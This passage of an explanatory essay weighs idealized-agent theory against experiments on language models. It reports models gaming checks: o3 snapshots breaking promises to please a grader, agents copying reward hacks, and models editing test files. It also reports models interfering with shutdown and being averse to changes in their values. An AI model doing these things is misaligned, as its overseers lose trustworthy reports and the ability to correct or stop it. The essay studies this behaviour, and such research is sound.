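1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
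2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

They tested snapshots from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
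|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Højmark and colleagues also asked neutral style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, at four points in the run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader against users, leadership and EU law more often as the run went on. The results changed much less when two of those other authorities disagreed in the documents, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

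The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was also clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

The models tried to please the grader, which is milder than taking it over. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained to pass programming tests came closer to Dewey's prediction, because both learned to edit the test files. But their training had rewarded those edits, so the rival explanation predicts them equally well. The change in the models' programming style is more informative. Højmark and colleagues found that one of the models, based on gpt-oss-120b, had also become far more sensitive to the grader's supposed style preferences. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from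 2 to 15. Learning only to edit tests would not explain these changes in style.

This supports part of the mechanism, because the models' behavior depended on what they believed the grader wanted. It does not show that they calculated future reward, as AIXI does. They received no reward during the tests, although some reasoned as if they were being graded. The method also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose.

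*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in groups, using 20,111 agents built on released models with fixed weights. The agents were given programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. Agents using gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

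Some of this behavior fits a reward-seeker. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents in teams cheated in only 4 of 68 cases when their instructions omitted this statement and the record was still empty. But an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. This fits a reward-seeker badly, since it should have learned from the rejection that the method did not work. Vaid offers two explanations, that an accepted cheat serves as permission and that any visible cheat supplies a working method, and neither requires an agent to maximize anything.

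The models also behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A theorem about reward-maximizers cannot explain why one commercial model cheats and another does not unless someone first measures how closely each resembles a reward-maximizer.

### Resisting shutdown

Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that an agent maximizing expected utility would usually have an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. In 2024, Thornley proved a stricter result, that under six assumptions an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button.

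Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested leading language models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, first released in 2025. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. They did so up to 97% of the time in some conditions. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instruction. Surprisingly, models were less likely to comply when the instruction was in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message.

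The outcome therefore matches the prediction for some models under some instructions. But rewording the instructions does not change how much of the task remains, and the remaining task is an idealized agent's reason to resist shutdown. A defender of the theory could reply that the wording changes the model's goal. That may be true, but unless the theory specifies how, it is compatible with any rate of resistance. The rival explanation also fits these results, since developers reward models for finishing tasks and a shutdown prevents them from finishing.

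An experiment could test whether a model resists shutdown because it maximizes expected utility or because it has a habit of pushing through obstacles. It would keep the instruction fixed and vary what the model would lose by being shut down. An expected-utility maximizer should resist more when more of its goal is at stake, and not at all when it has nothing left to gain. Resistance from habit should depend much less on the stakes. The experiments by Cullen and colleagues came close to this test. Influencing shutdown raised the expected score in every question, so a maximizer of that score would have chosen it every time. Neither of their language models did so consistently before special training.

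Some evidence also comes from models' stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked models how they would regard a future in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. The paper adds that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Becoming coherent

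Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used this kind of reasoning to argue that advanced AI systems would tend to become expected-utility maximizers. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published the opposite prediction, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, and called it the hot mess theory. Both predictions were published before the main experiments, so hindsight is less of a problem here than elsewhere.

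Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it preferred, swapping the order to cancel any bias towards the first option. They then fitted a utility to each event. In their statistical model, the probability that a network prefers x to y is:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

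Here μ is an event's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility across answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of utilities predicts a network's choices well, those choices are close to consistent.

Preferences were more consistent in larger models. If a model chose at random between each pair of events, a quarter of all sets of three would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but fewer than 1% did in the largest models. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which is how an expected-utility maximizer would value it. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

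In up to 40% of answers, then, a model did not choose what it apparently valued most. Mazeika and colleagues also report a trend that fits coherence badly. Larger models' choices between money now and money later more closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which also describes people's choices. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1n when it is n months away. It prefers 1,000 dollars today to 1,080 next month, because 1,080/1.1 is about 982. But it prefers 1,080 dollars in thirteen months to 1,000 in twelve, since those are worth about 470 and 455. After twelve months it will switch to the 1,000, so someone could profit by trading with it, as with the drinks. An agent with a fixed discount factor, like those in most of the theorems, never reverses its choice this way.

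Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency in a different way, by asking models the same question at least 30 times and examining the errors. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a bias. A model that gives a different answer each time has variance. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

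They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety questionnaires. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

This share can rise even when behaviour becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 40, and a large one has 5 and 15. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although the variance falls by more than half. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks to imitate a simple optimizer. Larger networks reduced both kinds of error, but bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

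The two studies are therefore compatible. Short questions about preferences reveal a fairly stable ranking, while long tasks reveal noise in acting on it, just as a chess player can want to win every game and still blunder differently each time. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers but does not change the bias, so a developer who combines many attempts gets a more coherent system than any single attempt suggests. Combining attempts is harder when the actions can't be undone.

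Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose scoring they believed matched what people wanted. They expect most errors in very capable models to come from badly specified goals, because training would reduce the other kinds of error. Their results are some evidence against the models they tested having a long-term plan to pursue the wrong goal, but provide little reassurance about a model whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

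### Approximating the universal predictor

AIXI predicts by taking a weighted average over programs, a method called Solomonoff induction that dates from 1964. The more recent claim is that ordinary training pushes networks towards the same kind of prediction. Unlike the other four predictions, this one comes with a derivation. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, the network with the lowest possible average loss predicts as a Bayesian would.

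Suppose half of all sources always produce 1s and the other half toss a fair coin for each bit. After three 1s in a row, the first kind of source is eight times as likely as the second, so the best prediction gives another 1 a probability of 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%. A network can learn this rule in training without anyone programming it in, because any other prediction has a higher average loss.

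*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) tested five types of network in three sizes. Researchers can calculate the ideal Bayesian predictor exactly for one kind of data, sequences in which each bit depends on a variable number of earlier bits. The largest transformer matched this predictor on sequences of 256 bits, and the largest LSTM, an older type of network, came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. A transformer that had learned the general rule would have kept working, so these transformers had probably learned a version tied to the length of their training sequences.

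Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal computer. Those networks did somewhat better than random guessing on unfamiliar kinds of sequence. The proof that such training converges to Solomonoff induction assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. The researchers call this unrealistic.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through LSTMs with random weights, fed some of the output through further random networks, and trained a transformer on the results. This data contained no facts about the world, only patterns that a computation can produce. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple test datasets better than chance, and larger versions did better. When Bloem then trained the model on real data, including natural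 language and code, it learned faster and generalized better than a model trained from scratch. Memorized text can't easily explain these results, because the first stage of training included no human writing.

The prediction holds fairly well in small experiments, but AIXI's guarantee does not carry over to approximations of it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the extra error an approximation can make. If training leaves a network within η bits of the ideal predictor, its extra error averaged over all environments is at most proportional to η, but in a single environment with prior weight w, the extra error can be as large as a multiple of η/w.

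A simple worst case is a network that guesses at random for the 1,000 bits after a string of probability one in a million. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its average loss, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to correct it. But on a sequence that starts with that string, those 1,000 predictions are useless, with a total squared error of 500. If the environment that produces the sequence has a weight of about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total error in it is at most about 14.

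Li and Teng use this result to explain why models can score well on benchmarks and still fail badly in rare situations. A quantilizer's learned base distribution can fail in the same way. They also prove that if no environment becomes more than C times as common after training as before, the extra error, averaged over the new mix of environments, is at most proportional to log C + Cη. This bound supports adding training data on rare but important tasks, so the theory is useful in practice even where its guarantee fails.

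All of this concerns prediction. None of these experiments tests whether training also produces AIXI's way of choosing actions.

### Conveying human values

Early writers on AI safety emphasized that human values are complex and largely unspoken. Mazeika and colleagues recall a standard example in which a machine told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, because its programmers never thought to rule that out.

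In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* that language models had largely overturned the prediction that human values would be hard to *specify*, meaning hard to turn into a usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. GPT-4 could judge ordinary moral situations about as sensibly as most people, and developers could use its judgements as a description of human values that nobody had to write by hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others associated with MIRI replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making a system act on that understanding. Barnett had anticipated this reply, and argued that earlier writers had also expected specifying values to be hard.

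The first scoring rule cannot settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about what the original prediction was. Scoring each possible meaning of the prediction separately is more useful.

The prediction that machines would not recognize obvious human values has failed. Any current AI assistant can identify cooking the family cat as wrong. MIRI's defenders say that MIRI never made this prediction.

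The prediction has done better when read as the claim that nobody could easily produce a score that is safe to optimize. In the best-of-n experiments, choosing the answer that a reward model scored highest eventually made the answers worse as n grew. A network's judgement can be good on typical cases and bad on the unusual ones that a search turns up, so Barnett's point is strongest for systems that do not optimize hard against that judgement.

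The prediction that understanding would not be enough has the most direct support. In one transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, the late o3 snapshot recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, makes the promise and breaks it. They chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often such reasoning occurs, but the behaviour was common under those conditions, at a rate of 87%. Every agent in Vaid's experiments also had the rule against cheating in its instructions.

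Choices can also conflict with stated values when no grader is involved. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers to many paired questions that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. The estimate is based on one-letter answers to artificial choices, so it may not predict what the model would do with real lives at stake. The same researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of US citizens. This reduced its political bias, including in situations not part of the training, which suggests that developers can teach models at least some values by example.

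### Verdicts

| Prediction | Outcome | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Agents go after their reward | Partly correct: some models follow the grader against their developers, but mostly by pleasing it rather than taking it over | Partly supported: behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, but nobody has shown that the models plan for future reward |
| Agents resist shutdown | Correct for some models under some instructions | Unclear: a trained habit of finishing tasks would explain much of it |
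| Capable systems become coherent maximizers | Partly correct for stated preferences, doubtful for long tasks | Unclear: nobody has shown that pressure to avoid exploitable choices caused the consistency |
| Strong learners approximate universal prediction | Correct in small experiments, though not on longer sequences | Supported for prediction, by a derivation and by experiments |
| Human values are hard to convey | Wrong about recognizing values, better supported about optimizing for them and acting on them | Partly supported: some models act against wishes they can describe |

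Two of the five matches, on reward and on prediction, rest on experiments that also challenge the rival explanation, which is enough to reject premise 7 in its strongest form. But no one could have used the theorems to predict the 87%, 94% or 97% figures, or to identify which models would behave well.

### What would count against the theory

Defenders of the theory can object that its theorems concern agents that maximize exactly and plan far ahead, and a language model answering a question may do neither. The objection is fair, but anyone who discounts Vaid's results on rejected cheats for this reason must also discount the results on accepted cheats, which support the theory.

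The objection would also make the theory impossible to test if its defenders could decide after each experiment whether a model was enough of an agent. To avoid this, they need to measure how closely a network resembles an idealized agent without relying on the behaviour they want to predict. They could use the amount of reinforcement learning a model has had, or the length of the tasks it can complete. The theory would then predict that as this measure rises, behaviour moves towards what the theorem describes, unless developers train against it.

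The o3 experiment has this form, because it compares snapshots of the same model after different amounts of reinforcement learning. If researchers repeated it on a dozen training runs at different companies, without safety training, and models usually sided with the grader no more often as training continued, that would be strong evidence against the first prediction. There would be similarly strong evidence against the second if resistance to shutdown did not depend on how much a model stood to lose, even in models that plan over days. Evidence against the coherence prediction would be a rise in the total variance of what more capable agents achieve on tasks of fixed difficulty. A rise in variance's share of the error would not be enough, because that can happen while behaviour becomes steadier.

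For universal prediction, researchers can already calculate the ideal answer on some kinds of data, so if networks moved further from that ideal as they got larger, this would immediately count against the theory. The prediction about values is the hardest to test in this way, because its defenders and critics would first have to agree on which behaviour shows that a model has adopted a value and can't just describe it. Researchers could repeat the promise experiment on models trained to be honest. If these models kept their promises equally often whatever they believed about the grader, and continued to do so as they became more capable, that would be evidence that conveying a value is easier than the theory's defenders expect.

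## Whether idealized theory should still guide design

Premise 7 also includes the claim that theorems about idealized agents do not help anyone decide how to build a network. A mixed record of predictions is not enough to determine whether this claim is true, because developers may still learn from a theory which designs to avoid and what to measure, even if it fails to predict what a given model will do.

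### Reducing a problem to its assumptions

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a research programme that starts from AIXI and tries to replace its unrealistic parts. Kosoy accepts that a proof of safety would not bring certainty, but it would reduce the problem to gaining confidence in the proof's assumptions. Kosoy considers this much better than relying on a chain of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption. Security proofs in cryptography also depend on assumptions, and a secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Someone still has to check the real system, and for AI that may take knowledge of physics or cognitive science.

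Idealized theory helps design only if its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusions. In cryptography, a website can instantly compare a new password with the user's date of birth, whereas nobody could test a protocol against every possible attack. But Nayebi's theorem about corrigible agents assumes that the agent's learned values are nearly right in every situation, which is about as hard to check as whether the agent behaves well in every situation. Kosoy acknowledges that the theory is far from complete. The known efficient learning methods with guarantees assume that no mistake is irreversible, which is false wherever an agent can fall off a cliff.

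Kosoy also argues that experiments alone can't show whether a result will extend to larger models or new training methods, and that theory improves intuition even when nobody uses it to calculate anything. People who understand heat, work and entropy find it easier to think about engines. A sceptic could answer that steam engines had pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824.

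But Carnot's work also shows how an unrealistic model can be useful. Carnot studied an ideal engine that nobody can build and showed that no engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. Between 500 and 300 kelvin, for example, the limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40%. The limit holds even for designs Carnot never imagined. A few theorems about AI similarly use an idealized system to prove limits on real ones.

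### Starting with unlimited computing power

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a player's next move does not follow from the position the way each step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

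Some alignment theorists see this as a model for their own work. They practise unbounded analysis, which means first solving a problem for a computer with unlimited power. Anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less. Shannon's program was useless in practice, but he understood what kind of work chess requires, which Poe did not.

Shannon's work on secrecy supports the opposite view. In 1949 he proved that perfect secrecy against an attacker with unlimited computing power requires a key at least as long as the message. Alice's scheme is not perfectly secret, because such an attacker could try every key. If cryptographers had considered only unlimited attackers, they would have had to reject almost every system in use today. They made progress by including limits on computing power in their definitions.

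Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the interesting part of a problem. For example, an agent deciding whether to build a more capable successor could simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. A real agent could not do this, so it would need some other reason to trust a successor it can't fully predict. Careful theorists treat such an easy answer as a warning. They add a requirement, such as that the successor must be at least as large as its designer, and try again. But they have to notice the problem themselves, because they can't run the program and watch it fail.

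### Planning for machines nobody has built

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allow an entire encyclopaedia to be written on the head of a pin. In 2007 scientists in Israel printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Exploratory engineering is the study of what known laws permit before anyone can build it. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard propose applying it to AI. Testing and formal verification work only on a particular system that already exists, whereas a mathematical argument can cover a whole class of future agents. They exclude AIXI itself because no machine could run it, and use versions that need only finite computation.

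Their precedent is the confinement problem, which Butler Lampson identified in 1973. He asked how to stop a program from leaking the confidential data it works with, and observed that the program could send signals by varying how heavily it used the computer. His analysis came 23 years before Kocher's timing attacks, and it gave security researchers a problem to work on well before most of them had met it in practice.

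The analogy is weaker for remedies than for warnings. Muehlhauser and Hibbard report that designers can stop an agent from seizing control of its own inputs by defining its utility function in terms of its internal model of the world instead of a reward signal. That works if designers can write the utility function and find the right part of the model, but developers of trained networks can't reliably do either. Feynman also had an advantage over AI theorists, because the laws of physics apply to anything people build, while "maximizes reward" may not describe what a training run produces.

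Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends working with almost no experiments. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are. Altair argues that the powerful agents it is meant to explain do not exist yet, that building one just to study it would be too dangerous, and that current models do not show the phenomenon. Altair also argues that researchers already know the relevant laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what follows from them, and compares this to the theory of computation, much of which was developed before computers existed.

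A reply published with the essay objects that researchers already have two kinds of partly agent-like system to study, people and current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. Researchers have to find out by observation how far real systems behave like agents at all. The reply also suggests that computation may be a misleading example, since few intuitive ideas have turned out to have such a clean definition. People forget the mathematics that did not become useful, even though there is far more of it.

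Another commenter defends armchair theorizing with examples such as Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The critic answers that these ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them with experiments. Altair partly concedes this. Altair constantly worries about whether assumptions match reality and intends to apply the theory once it exists, but after more than three years has nothing definite enough to test.

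So the disagreement is partly about when to demand experiments. Demanding them from someone who is still looking for a definition is unreasonable, but anyone who uses a finished theorem to justify a design should expect to be asked for them. Altair's claim that there is nothing to learn from current models is harder to accept, because the late o3 snapshot, which changed its behaviour according to what it believed its grader wanted, would be a good first test for any proposed definition of pursuing a goal.

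### A proof undone by the size of a step

Some AI safety researchers agree that theory has served cryptography well but expect less from it in deep learning, because cryptographers can choose simple operations they know how to reason about, while a network's behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody chose. Defenders of idealized theory reply that cryptographers also rely on unproved assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, and that their proofs have still made computers much safer.

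One sceptic imagines a team with a computer-checked proof that its training method will produce a corrigible agent. The proof treats training as a smooth path, but a real training algorithm moves in discrete steps, and one of those steps takes the network down the wrong branch where the path divides.

A network with a single weight x is enough to show how this could happen. Suppose its training loss is (x² − 1)²/4, which is lowest at x = 1, where the network is safe, and at x = −1, where it is not. Training starts at x = 2. A smooth downhill path leads from 2 to 1 and stops there. The real algorithm repeatedly replaces x with:

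x − η(x³ − x)

With a step size η of 0.1, the first step leads to 1.4 and later steps approach 1. With η at 0.4, the first step leads to −0.4 and later steps approach −1, and the network is unsafe even though the theorem about the smooth path is correct.

Theorists could fix this by including the step size. Starting from 2, any step size below 1/3 leads to the safe value. A single training run would also have exposed the mistake. But the sceptic's story includes other possible causes, such as contractors who skip a stage of the training schedule, and no equation will include them all.

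### Limits on every algorithm

A theorem that covers every possible algorithm also covers trained networks, so nobody has to show that a network resembles an idealized agent. Kosoy gives a simple example in which an agent earns a reward only by entering a random password of n binary digits. With 20 digits, any agent that learns only from whether each guess was right needs at least 524,000 attempts on average. This applies to both AIXI and language models. But the theorem still makes assumptions about the environment, and an agent that can open a file containing the password needs only one attempt.

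Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a limit of this kind for alignment. N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. They stop when, with high probability, their estimates of how well each objective is met differ by at most ε. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least this many bits, up to a constant factor:

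M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the limit, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that developers should choose a short list of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values. The agents in the proof are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. This idealization strengthens the limit, as it does with Carnot's engine, because less capable agents could not do better on the same problem.

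However, the limit concerns the hardest cases, and real people's values may overlap enough to make agreement much easier. Agreement also doesn't guarantee alignment, because an AI system could agree with its developers about how good every outcome is and still pursue something else.

Two of Nayebi's more dramatic claims should be read cautiously. One calculation suggests that even two agents who already share a prior, but have limited computing power, could need more operations than there are atoms in the universe to reach approximate agreement. This is an upper bound on how long one particular method takes. Such a large bound makes the guarantee weak, as a loose reduction does in cryptography, but it does not show that the task is hard. Nayebi also calls reward hacking inevitable when there are very many possible situations, because any practical sample will miss some rare, harmful ones.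 But an agent will not necessarily find and exploit everything its developers missed. Nayebi's advice that developers concentrate their tests on the situations where failure would be most serious does not depend on reward hacking being inevitable.

### How training spreads traits

Other theorems describe the training process instead of the finished network. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. In a simplified version, responses take the place of organisms and reward takes the place of the number of offspring:

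change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to get more reward. Suppose 10% of a model's responses include a long explanation. Their average reward is 0.7 and that of the others is 0.5, perhaps because the model makes fewer mistakes when it explains its work. The covariance is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average reward over all responses is 0.52. If training copies responses in proportion to their reward, the share with long explanations rises by 3.5 percentage points in one round and reaches 76% after ten, although the grader never scored length. *Trait Hitchhiking* calls traits that spread this way hitchhikers.

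Price's full equation has a second term for any change that selection does not explain. With that term included, the equation is true of every population by algebra, so it predicts nothing on its own. Researchers can derive a prediction from it by calculating the covariance in advance and assuming that the second term is small. That assumption could easily fail in a network, because adjusting the weights to favour one response also changes many others. *Trait Hitchhiking* uses the equation to describe how traits that the reward does not target develop during training.

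Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures during reinforcement learning that make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want developers to be able to remove the cause of a harmful trait.

One trait that concerns them is reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026) defines in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. A model can seek reward without reward hacking, for example if it refrains from cheating on a test only because a grader might notice.

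*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only when training includes that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on every task. In a toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is varied enough. The variety needed plotted against the initial rarity is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

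Developers could act on this before they know whether a model resembles AIXI, for example by checking for reward-seeking whenever they add many new kinds of task. But the theory still has to explain why models differ. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This result is compatible with a theory in which the outcome depends on how varied the training was and how common reward-seeking was at the start. It would support that theory only if someone measured both factors for Olmo 3 and o3 and found that they explained the difference.

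Researchers also can't use these theories to detect a trait that never appears in the responses they sample during training, because they have no covariance to measure. They would therefore miss a model that behaves badly only in situations absent from its training.

### Security definitions for language models

Villa and colleagues avoid assumptions about a network's inner workings by describing an AI system as two procedures, one that learns from data and one that answers prompts. A rule φ determines whether an answer is acceptable, given the prompt and its context. The system is p-complete if its answers are acceptable with probability at least p when nobody is attacking it.

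They then define a security game like the one for Alice's encryption scheme. The attacker chooses the prompt and tries to get an unacceptable answer. Depending on the version, the attacker may also see the weights, alter the training data or insert text into the context. The attacker's advantage is the probability of success minus the failure rate the definition already allows, which is 1 − p. If p is 0.98 and an attacker succeeds 30% of the time, the advantage is 28 percentage points.

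In a common definition of confidentiality for training data, an attacker prepares two training sets that differ in a single item and tries to tell from the finished model which one the developers used. Villa and colleagues show that a system that is secure in this sense can't be useful. Suppose a classifier learns from 10,000 labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and that changing any one item changes the probability of each answer by at most one in a billion. Switching every label, one at a time, then changes the probability by at most one in 100,000, whereas a classifier that had learned anything from its labels would now call cats dogs.

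This holds for any method of learning, so a better network would not help. But the conflict depends on how strict the definition is. If each item may change the probability by one in a thousand, the same calculation rules nothing out. Developers must therefore accept some leakage, or decide which data is confidential and treat it differently.

A second theorem supports building a system from two models, one that writes answers and one that only accepts or rejects them. If the writer satisfies one criterion and the filter correctly judges another, the combination satisfies both. Suppose the writer fails at most 1% of the time and the filter at most 2%. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most 3%, even if their errors are related. Developers can rely on this bound without assuming independent errors, which they would need to assume to make the stronger claim that comes from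 multiplying the two rates. They also have to decide when an empty answer is acceptable, because users get one whenever the filter rejects something.

Villa and colleagues state that no program can implement φ, so nobody can run their games exactly. Developers must substitute human raters or another model, and the results depend on how good the substitute is. The theorem also assumes that both models withstand every efficient attacker. Cryptographers can often derive such a property from a hard mathematical problem, but for a trained network it remains an assumption.

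### Choosing n

Suppose a company uses best-of-n sampling for a coding assistant and has to choose n, the number of answers the model writes before a reward model picks one. For a typical request, 30% of the model's answers are correct, 69% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but so persuasive that the reward model ranks them above everything else. It ranks correct answers above plainly wrong ones. The company gets a correct answer if at least one of the n answers is correct and none is persuasively wrong, which has probability:

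0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ

The company also worries about rare harmful code, such as a command that deletes a customer's files. It tests 300,000 single answers and finds none harmful. With 95% confidence, the rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000. By the quantilizer bound, best-of-n can raise this rate by a factor of at most n.

| n | Correct answers | Upper limit on harmful answers |
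|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 73% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10 | 88% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 32 | 72% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the company can accept one harmful answer in 10,000, it should choose 10, which also gives the most correct answers. If it can accept only one in 25,000, it must either choose 4, which lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, or justify choosing 10 by running 750,000 tests and finding no harmful answers.

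The theory shows how the last column depends on n, and that relationship holds whatever the reward model gets wrong. It also implies that accuracy and safety need separate measurements. But the company has to measure the 30%, the 1% and the rate of harmful code itself, and a mistake about the 1% can matter a lot. If only 0.1% of answers were persuasively wrong, the best n would be 16 or 17, and choosing n = 100 would give 90% correct answers instead of 37%.

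The bound is elementary probability, and engineers could arguably have found it without any theory of agents. Quantilizer theory adds a reason to care about it, by showing that no other method with the same cap gets more expected utility than a quantilizer.

The bound also depends on which requests the company tests. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves deleting files, and these requests carry nearly all the danger. A random sample of 300,000 requests contains only about 300 of them. Finding no harmful answers among those 300 shows only that the rate for such requests is below about 1%, so at n = 10 the limit for a customer who asks to delete files is 10%. Following Nayebi's advice, the company could devote half its tests to these requests. If it again finds nothing harmful, the limit for them falls to one in 5,000. The other requests then get only half the tests, so their limit is also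 one in 5,000, and the company may want to use a smaller n for them or pay for more testing.
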